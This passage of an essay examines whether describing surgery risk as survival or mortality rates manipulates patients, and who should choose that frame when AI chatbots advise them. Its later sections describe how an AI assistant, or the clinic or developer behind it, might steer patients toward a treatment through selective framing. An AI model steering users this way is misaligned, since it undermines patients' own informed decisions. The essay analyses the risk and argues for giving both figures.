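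Director argues that framing isn't trickery if it leads a patient to the correct belief that surgery is right for them. But some versions of the trickery account also count misdirected attention and inappropriate emotions as trickery. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Renzo holds that someone can manipulate us into doing what we have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. Suppose surgery is the better choice for a patient because 90% survive it and only 85% survive the drug treatment. If the patient chooses surgery because the word "survive" is comforting, the surgeon may have manipulated them into the right decision.

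Director also points out that broad definitions of manipulation cover harmless behaviour, such as asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of an action. This appeals partly to the person's feelings, but it usually isn't wrong. The example shows that some manipulation is acceptable, but it doesn't show that a surgeon's use of framing is acceptable.

The encyclopedia describes a more moderate view, that manipulation is presumed to be wrong, but the presumption sometimes doesn't apply and is sometimes outweighed by stronger reasons. Even when stronger reasons justify manipulation, it is better to achieve the same result without it. The surgeon can usually do that by saying, "I recommend the operation because five more patients in 100 survive it than survive with the drug." Yeo similarly argues that an open recommendation may work as well as framing without misleading anybody. Someone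 who defends steering therefore has to explain why an honest recommendation wouldn't be enough.

### The argument from unavoidability

Some defenders of steering reply that it can't be avoided. Brooks (2013), in *Should we nudge informed consent?*, argues that people always choose in some context, so we should ask how best to nudge them and not whether to do so. Director's version has four steps:

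1. Every way of describing the operation pushes the patient towards one choice or the other.
2. If pushing the patient is wrong, every description the surgeon could use is wrong in that respect.
3. A wrong that all the options share can't be a reason for choosing one of them over another.
4. The surgeon should therefore choose the description that is best for the patient.

The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation challenges this kind of argument with an example. Jones is travelling to a job interview on a crowded train, can't avoid bumping into other passengers, and takes advantage of this to push a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse the deliberate push.

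Director replies that the example shows only that we shouldn't nudge people into harm. To test this, suppose Jones knows that a stranger would reach their destination sooner by changing trains here, and pushes the stranger onto the platform. The stranger arrives early and unhurt, but can still complain that Jones had no right to make that decision. Taking control of people's choices is therefore a reason not to push them, even when the push does no harm.

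The second step is also doubtful, because some descriptions influence people more than others. By the earlier rough estimate, giving both the survival and mortality rates removes most of the influence, so the argument can't justify giving only the survival rate.

The argument works better for the influence that remains, such as any effect of the figures' order. If neither order is neutral, it seems reasonable to choose the one that better suits what the patient wants. Director would go further and let the surgeon give only one figure, arguing that framing doesn't undermine consent. But that conclusion depends on the earlier arguments about deception and manipulation, not on the fact that some influence is unavoidable.

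### What carries over to an AI adviser?

What follows extends these philosophers' arguments about doctors to AI systems. Director defends steering only by people who act in good faith and consider the patient's wishes, and relies on the doctor's duty to care for the patient. An AI system that answers a patient's question the evening before surgery may not meet these conditions.

On the usual view, software has no professional duties, so any duty of care belongs to the organisations behind it. A hospital that offers its patients an AI assistant already owes them this duty. The developer of a general chatbot is more like the bicycle seller, because it has not agreed to act as anybody's doctor. But patients may still rely on the chatbot for advice, and it may draw on far more medical knowledge than they have. Reliance and unequal knowledge were two of the reasons for expecting more from a surgeon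 than from a seller. The developer may therefore have an adviser's responsibility to inform people fully, but not a doctor's justification for steering them.

The assistant could learn the patient's aims by asking, but a developer who sets one framing policy for everyone can't know what each patient wants. In the earlier model of 100 patients, either frame would steer at least 40 of them the wrong way. An assistant that knows a patient's aims has less need to steer. If someone writes that they dread living in pain, it can say openly that the drug may suit them better.

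The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that algorithms or language models may one day reliably predict that patients would be glad to have had a treatment they now refuse, which raises the question of why doctors should still respect the refusal. If part of the answer is respect for the patient's own decision, an accurate prediction doesn't permit an assistant to get around that decision through its choice of words.

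Good faith is also hard to establish. Philosophers dispute whether a language model has intentions, and the companies behind it may have several motives. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can reason well while being nudged, but that the nudge's designers may be directing this reasoning towards their own ends. A developer might prefer reassuring answers because users enjoy them, and a clinic that deploys an assistant might earn more from surgery than from drugs.

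Doctors have mixed motives too. *Blameworthy bumping?* (Miyata-Sturm, 2019) cites a study in which doctors who lost income made up 10% of the loss by performing more caesarean sections, which paid better than vaginal births. So a patient can't be sure that a surgeon is acting in good faith either, but can at least ask who is giving the advice and what they stand to gain. These interests are harder to see when one company trains the model and another writes its instructions.

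A developer may steer people without intending to. Miyata-Sturm calls this "bumping" and argues that people can be to blame for it. Doctors are reckless if they know that their wording could harm patients and take no precautions, and negligent if they fail to learn what their role requires them to know about its effects. They are not to blame for failing to know what they couldn't reasonably have found out.

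By this standard, a developer who sells a medical assistant without testing how it words risks may be negligent, since researchers have known about survival and mortality framing for more than forty years. Ignoring test results that show the assistant steers patients would be reckless. A hospital that uses the assistant is less to blame if the developer hid the problem, but it could have run simple tests of its own.

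Blaming the developer doesn't settle whether the patient's consent is valid, because the patient gives that consent to the surgeon the next morning. A third party can invalidate consent. If a family forces a relative to agree to donate a kidney, the surgeon shouldn't rely on that agreement. If framing undermines consent by distorting the patient's reasoning, it does so whether the frame came from a surgeon or a chatbot. Some philosophers instead think it is enough for the surgeon to give the patient a fair opportunity to decide, in which case the chatbot's answer wouldn't invalidate the consent.

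On either view, the surgeon can ask what the patient has read and give both the survival and mortality figures before asking for a decision. This can't help a patient who never sees the surgeon because they read "10% die" in a chatbot's answer.

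## Who should choose the frame?

Health departments, hospitals and professional societies already choose a frame whenever they publish survival or mortality rates. For example, experts in New York and the United Kingdom publish the same kind of heart surgery result in opposite frames.

### How heart surgery results reach the public

New York State publishes mortality rates. Its Department of Health set up a reporting system for heart surgery in 1989 with guidance from a Cardiac Advisory Committee, according to the University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative*. One of the programme's goals is to help patients make better decisions about their care. Newsday's *LI hospitals perform well on treating patients with heart disease, report says* reports that the committee has more than 25 experts and that the state lists doctors by name. The department adjusts the rates for risk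 so that a hospital doesn't look worse for treating sicker patients.

In the UK, the Society for Cardiothoracic Surgery, the surgeons' professional body, publishes survival rates. Its *Outcome Data* explains how to read charts of each hospital's risk-adjusted survival to discharge. The society describes the risk adjustment at length but doesn't say why it chose survival. It does say that patients need reassurance that someone has reviewed their surgeon's or hospital's results. A wish to reassure patients would favour survival figures, but we can't tell whether that was the reason.

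The Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership (HQIP) commissions the national audit behind these charts. Its *Adult Cardiac Surgery (NACSA) Context Page* says the survival rate is used because it gives a "clear and concise view" of each hospital's performance, but a mortality rate would be just as clear and concise.

British patients have also seen the audit's results reported as mortality rates. *UK Heart Surgery* (Cosgriff, Hickey and colleagues, 2013), a report for patients, includes the fall in deaths after coronary bypass surgery from 2.2% in 2001 to 1.6% in 2011. That is a drop of more than a quarter, but in a survival frame it would be a rise from 97.8% to 98.4%, which sounds small. HQIP's *Adult Cardiac Surgery* (2019) gives both mortality and survival rates for operations between April 2015 and March 2018, when 1.82% of patients died in hospital and 98.18% survived.

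Hospitals can then change the frame again. Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, announced in *NYS Report Ranks Northwell Cardiac Surgery* that two of its hospitals had "the state's best survival rates", although the state reports mortality. When it announced later results in *Northwell cardiac surgery cardiology programs rank among New Yorks best*, it compared deaths instead. After one type of heart valve replacement, Lenox Hill Hospital had a risk-adjusted mortality rate of 0.58%, compared with 2.22% across the state. The hospital's mortality rate was about a quarter of the state's, but its survival rate was less than two percentage points higher (99.42% against 97.78%). A hospital with a good record may therefore have more to gain from a mortality frame.

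The organisation that first publishes a figure doesn't control the frame in which patients read it. An AI system that summarises the state's report for a patient could change the frame again.

### What official guidance recommends

NICE, which issues guidelines for the health service in England, tells clinicians in its guideline on shared decision making to "use both positive and negative framing." Its example is a treatment that succeeds for 97 of 100 people and fails for 3. NICE also suggests pictures that show both frames at once, and it prefers "10 in 100" to "10%". A surgeon who followed this advice would say that 90 of 100 patients survive and 10 die. NICE doesn't specify which figure should come first, although its example starts with the successes.

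The International Patient Decision Aid Standards cover tools that help patients choose between treatments. The original checklist, the IPDAS Collaboration's *IPDAS 2005* (2005), recommends "both positive and negative frames [e.g. showing both survival and death rates]". The 122 people who helped agree the criteria came from 14 countries and included patients and policy makers as well as researchers and health professionals, so the rule has broader support than one written only by experts.

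By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't recommend giving both frames in its advice to drug companies on advertising to consumers, *Presenting Quantitative Efficacy and Risk Information in Direct-to-Consumer (DTC) Promotional Labeling* (2023). The advice cites a randomised study of "placebo and framing information", but only to support giving results for the comparison group alongside those for the drug.

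The FDA advises companies not to emphasise how unlikely a serious risk is. If 2% of patients in a trial had bleeding that required hospital treatment, the company shouldn't write "only 2%". By the same reasoning, "98% of patients had no serious bleeding" would be hard to defend, because it also emphasises that the risk is small. The advice isn't binding, and it doesn't apply to a surgeon talking to a patient.

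The difference makes sense given who the guidance is for. The FDA can predict that a company selling a drug will want the drug's risks to seem small, so it can counter that. NICE and the decision aid standards are for people who help patients decide. These people may not all share the same bias, so asking them for both figures is safer.

Publishing a standard doesn't mean that people will follow it. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* examined 198 Dutch decision aids that met the international standards in 2021. Although 160 used numbers such as percentages, only 10, about 5% of all the aids, used "neutral framing", which may mean giving both figures. Visual formats such as icon arrays appeared in 91, and some of those may have shown both outcomes. If neutral framing does mean giving both figures, a decision aid could apparently meet the standards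 overall without doing so in its text.

### What developers' rules leave open

OpenAI and Anthropic publish some rules for their models that bear on framing. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells the assistant not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own and lists selective emphasis as one form of steering. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to create false impressions, even through technically true statements or selective emphasis.

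Neither rule clearly forbids saying only that 90% survive, which is true but emphasises one outcome. OpenAI's rule concerns steering in pursuit of an agenda, and a model that writes "90% survive" because the phrase was common in its training data may not have an agenda. Anthropic's rule concerns false impressions, and a patient who hears the survival rate may understand that the other 10% die. Anthropic also allows Claude to choose what to emphasise out of compassion, provided it doesn't mislead. Readers could disagree about whether giving only the survival rate is compassionate or selective.

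These rules therefore don't settle whether a patient should hear the survival rate or the mortality rate. Giving both would comply with them, so a developer could adopt that policy without changing its principles. But unless the developer explicitly instructs or trains the model to give both, the model has to interpret the general rules in every conversation.

### Whose decision the wording should serve

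To judge who should choose the frame, we need to know what a good frame would achieve. Schroeder argues that scientists who advise policy-makers should present their results in whatever way best helps the policy-maker reach an informed decision, as doctors should for patients. The presentation should depend on the evidence and the audience's values, not on the scientist's values. Two scientists with the same evidence and audience should therefore present it in roughly the same way.

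Schroeder contrasts this with a "laissez-faire" model, in which scientists may choose any presentation that is honest and clear. Its defenders can appeal to scientists' freedom of speech, but the model lets scientists influence people in ways that are hard for those people to detect. A patient who reads one sentence from a chatbot is in a similar position, because the patient can't tell from "90% survive" why the chatbot didn't write "10% die".

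Helping a patient decide means paying attention to what the patient cares about. If a patient wears a "meat is murder" T-shirt, Schroeder says, the doctor should point out that a medicine contains gelatin. The doctor probably doesn't need to mention this to a patient who is eating a ham sandwich. But doctors shouldn't accept every stated preference without question. If someone facing major surgery says that pain doesn't bother her and she doesn't need to hear about pain relief, the doctor should make sure she means it.

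Schroeder's framework supports giving both the survival and the mortality figure. Under this framework, a presentation is complete when it includes the information in every form likely to matter to the decision, subject to practical limits. Both forms matter to a patient whose choice depends on the frame. The framework also counts against saying only that surgery "cuts deaths by a third", since a relative risk alone does little to help people decide. NICE recommends absolute risks for patients, and the FDA wants companies to put them next to any relative figure.

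In *Using Democratic Values in Science*, Schroeder (2016) imagines Jane, a palliative care doctor who is convinced that her dying patient, John, is about to make a mistake. John wants to stay lucid even if that means agony. Jane suspects that he would accept a painkiller if she stressed the relief and played down the effect on his mind. The usual rules of informed consent forbid her from presenting the choice that way. Schroeder argues that she can't reasonably complain, because the decision belongs to John.

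Scientists who advise a government have a stronger complaint if someone asks them to present results in a way that favours a policy they oppose, because they are citizens and the policy is partly theirs. A developer has no such share in a patient's operation, so its staff are in a position like Jane's, however strongly they believe that surgery saves lives.

By this standard, the best person to choose the frame is someone who can serve the patient's values and has little opportunity to substitute their own. Here is how an AI system might answer "How risky is this operation?" under each candidate:

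| Who chooses | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| The patient | The system asks which figures the patient wants and gives those |
| The surgeon | Wording that the surgeon has approved for this patient |
| The hospital or company offering the system | "90% survive", or both figures, depending on its policy |
| The developer | The same default for everyone, such as "90 of 100 survive and 10 die" |
| A regulator or professional body | Both figures in a required format |
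| The public | The default that a citizens' panel has voted for |

### Asking the patient

The argument for letting patients choose the frame is that they are the ones who will have the operation. An AI system could ask them which figures they want or offer a setting. The 2005 decision aid checklist already includes letting patients choose between words, numbers and diagrams, so a choice of frame would be a small addition. Anthropic's constitution also says that someone with a difficult diagnosis may not want to hear how likely a treatment is to work, and tells Claude to find out gently what they want to know.

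Asking patients which frame they prefer also requires choosing a frame. "Do you want to know your chance of dying?" brings death to mind before the patient has seen any figures. "Would you like to hear your chance of survival?" encourages a yes and doesn't mention death. "Would you like the survival rate, the mortality rate or both?" still has to list one first. This is a smaller problem than the original one, because a patient who picks "both" will see both figures however the system asked.

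A more serious problem is that many patients might choose to hear only about survival. Nearly everyone in the small interview study mentioned earlier preferred positive wording. Patients may be entitled to avoid figures that upset them, but preferring good news doesn't mean they want to be talked into surgery. As with the patient who says pain doesn't bother her, someone should check what the preference means before relying on it. A setting the patient chose months ago for a question about a minor illness would be weak evidence.

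A setting that lets patients choose the frame also needs a default, so the developer still chooses the frame for everyone who never changes the setting.

A better approach is to give both figures first and then offer a choice. The system could say, "Of 100 patients, 90 survive the first month and 10 die. Would you like me to keep including figures like these?" The patient then knows what they are accepting or declining. Some patients may not want to hear the odds at all, so if a patient seems frightened and hasn't asked about risk, the system could first ask whether they want any figures.

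### Can patients hand over their values?

A system could ask what matters to the patient, rather than asking about frames, and then choose the wording that fits. In *Managing Values in Science*, Winsberg (2024) gives reasons to doubt that this would work. Winsberg criticizes proposals in which the public tells scientists its values, or scientists disclose theirs, so that research can serve people who don't share the scientists' priorities. These proposals all assume that values can be "packaged for transfer", as if one person could write them on a list and hand it to another.

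Winsberg gives the example of someone who wants to cross a road as a truck approaches and asks an expert whether there is time. To say yes or no, the expert must estimate when the truck will arrive and weigh the harm of being hit against the benefit of getting across. If the person adds, "Please err on the side of my safety," the expert still doesn't know by how much.

The values in this example are utilities. People don't know all their utilities and can't fully separate the influence of their values from that of their beliefs. Scientific work can also involve far more utilities than anyone could list. Winsberg describes a model of minimum alcohol prices in South Africa that divided drinkers into five groups by wealth. Using ten groups could have revealed a shift of wealth between the poorest tenth and the next tenth. Whether to show this depends on how much someone cares about poverty compared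 with lives saved, both now and decades later. The researchers faced many other choices of this kind.

An AI system that chose a frame to suit the patient's values would have the same problem. Suppose a patient writes, "Avoiding lasting pain matters a lot to me." In the earlier example, surgery was better than the drug only for patients who rated life with pain above about 0.94 out of 1. A patient who rates it at 0.96 and one who rates it at 0.80 could both write that sentence. If the system used the mortality frame to discourage surgery, it would steer the patient with the 0.96 rating towards the wrong treatment.

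Winsberg's criticism is weaker when patients choose the wording themselves. The system can follow an instruction such as "Give me both figures" without knowing the patient's utilities. Winsberg considers letting the public give instructions like this, but points out that people often lack the expertise to make the decisions involved. Choosing between five and ten wealth groups, for example, requires some understanding of the model. It is much easier to choose between "90 survive", "10 die" and both, so framing is one of the better decisions to leave to the people it affects.

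### The surgeon and the hospital

The surgeon can fit the information to the patient better than anyone else. Older age, diabetes and heart failure all raise the risk of heart surgery, as SCTS explains, so the average survival rate may be wrong for a particular person. The surgeon can also ask the patient to explain the figures in their own words, a method that NICE calls "teach back". This would reveal a misunderstanding that neither of them had noticed.

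But a surgeon may, like Jane, be convinced that one treatment is best and word the risk to favor it. Surgeons also aren't there when a patient asks a chatbot the evening before the operation. They could approve a sentence in advance for the hospital's assistant to use, such as "Of 100 patients like you, 90 survive the first month and 10 die." This would also leave a record that others could check for bias.

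The hospital or company that offers the assistant knows less about each patient, but it knows more than the developer about its patients as a group. A hospice and a surgical clinic, for instance, might reasonably provide different details about the same operation. Patients can also hold a hospital responsible for what its assistant tells them.

The main objection to letting the organisation choose the frame is that it may benefit from the patient's choice. A surgical clinic could instruct its assistant to give only survival rates, and every answer would be true. Even a clinic that prefers to give both figures might fear losing patients to a competitor that didn't mention deaths. A reasonable limit would be to let organisations add information but not leave out the survival or mortality rate.

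### The developer's default

For many users of a general chatbot, only the developer's staff can choose the frame in advance. They can also test a model's wording across thousands of operations before releasing it, which no single surgeon or patient could do.

The same reach makes a poor default more harmful. Surgeons' habits differ, so some will mention survival and others death. If all patients use the same chatbot, its default pushes them in the same direction. By the earlier rough estimate, if 100,000 patients with evenly balanced choices relied on one chatbot, changing its default from survival to mortality would change about 32,000 decisions. If it gave both figures, reversing their order would change about 9,000. These numbers illustrate the scale but don't predict what would happen in hospitals.

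A developer who knows about framing effects and lets the model use whatever wording it learned is also making a decision. Winsberg similarly argues that scientists who follow a conventional method are making a choice, because they could always have departed from it.

Researchers could test whether a chatbot follows Schroeder's principle that a presentation shouldn't depend on who gives it. They would give the chatbot the same medical record and question each time, changing only the name of the organisation offering the service. If it wrote "90% survive" more often for a surgical clinic than for an insurer, the presumed interests of those organisations would be influencing the wording. The patient's needs couldn't justify that difference, though the test wouldn't show which frame was right.

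### Regulators and professional bodies

A regulator can require every clinic to mention deaths, so no clinic loses patients by being the only one that mentions them. Regulators and professional bodies also have procedures for consulting experts and patients. The decision aid standards show that these groups can agree on a rule for survival and mortality figures.

However, medical expertise isn't enough to decide which outcome deserves more emphasis. New York's health department and the British surgeons' society both had expert advice but chose different frames. Regulators can also be slow, and rules for leaflets may not fit conversations with a chatbot. The Dutch decision aids suggest that voluntary standards may have little effect on wording.

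Requiring both figures would avoid some of these problems, because the regulator wouldn't have to decide whether patients should think more about survival or death. Compliance would also be fairly easy to check for medical chatbots, since testers could ask about many operations and count the answers that included both figures. Checking what surgeons say in private consultations is much harder.

### A vote on the default

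A developer's default affects many people, so there is a case for letting the public choose it. Schroeder similarly proposes that scientists who advise governments should favour the values more common among the public and policy-makers when they can't fit their results to everybody's values. Schroeder excludes racist values and others that have no legitimate place in politics, and allows that groups whose views have been neglected in politics may deserve extra weight.

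This works less well for an operation, which is the patient's own decision. In the earlier model of 100 patients, a default based on the more common preference would be the survival frame, which would lead the 40 patients who were better off with the drug to have the wrong treatment. The majority has no more right to steer them than Jane has to steer John. Schroeder likewise applies the preference for common values to public policy but leaves patients free to follow their own values.

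The public could more reasonably vote for a rule that helps every patient decide, such as giving both the survival and mortality figures. For example, a citizens' panel could hear evidence, discuss it and choose a default for medical chatbots.

Winsberg raises practical doubts about panels of this kind. Members need experts to explain the options, and those experts may bring in their own values. It is also unclear who should prevail if the experts and the panel disagree. Survival and mortality frames are much easier to explain than an economic model, but someone would still have to choose how to word the briefing. "The survival frame persuades more people to have surgery" and "the mortality frame puts more people off surgery" describe the same result. The organisers could give each version to half of the members and compare their votes. A large difference would suggest that the wording had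 influenced the outcome.

### Choosing a rule and choosing a sentence

These candidates can share the decision. One could set a rule, such as "give the survival and mortality figures for the same patients over the same period," and a surgeon or an AI system would then have to word the answer for each patient.

Choosing the frame by a rule makes it harder to steer individuals. The people who write the rule don't know who will ask or which way that person is leaning. A surgeon, or a chatbot with access to a long conversation, may notice that the patient is wavering and choose the frame most likely to sway the decision. Others can also read and criticise a published rule, whereas a sentence written for one patient may never reach anyone else. The answer should still be tailored to the patient in other ways, such as which complications it mentions.

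A rule can be one-sided too. Always giving the survival rate alone would treat all patients alike, but push them all towards surgery. It therefore makes sense to divide the responsibility. Professional bodies could require both figures as a minimum, and patients would help set this requirement, as they did with the decision aid standards. Developers would make both figures the default and test whether their models provide them. Hospitals could add details, and patients could ask for less information. The surgeon would check what the patient had understood before accepting their consent.

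A patient who asked "How risky is this operation?" would then read something like "Of 100 patients who have this operation, 90 survive the first month and 10 die." The rule would also need to cover the order of the figures. When a patient asks about dying, giving the deaths first is natural. When the question favours neither outcome, a fixed order is easier to check, while a random order avoids pushing everyone the same way. If the system chooses at random, it should keep the same order throughout a conversation. Otherwise, a patient comparing surgery with a drug might see survivors first for one and deaths first for the other.
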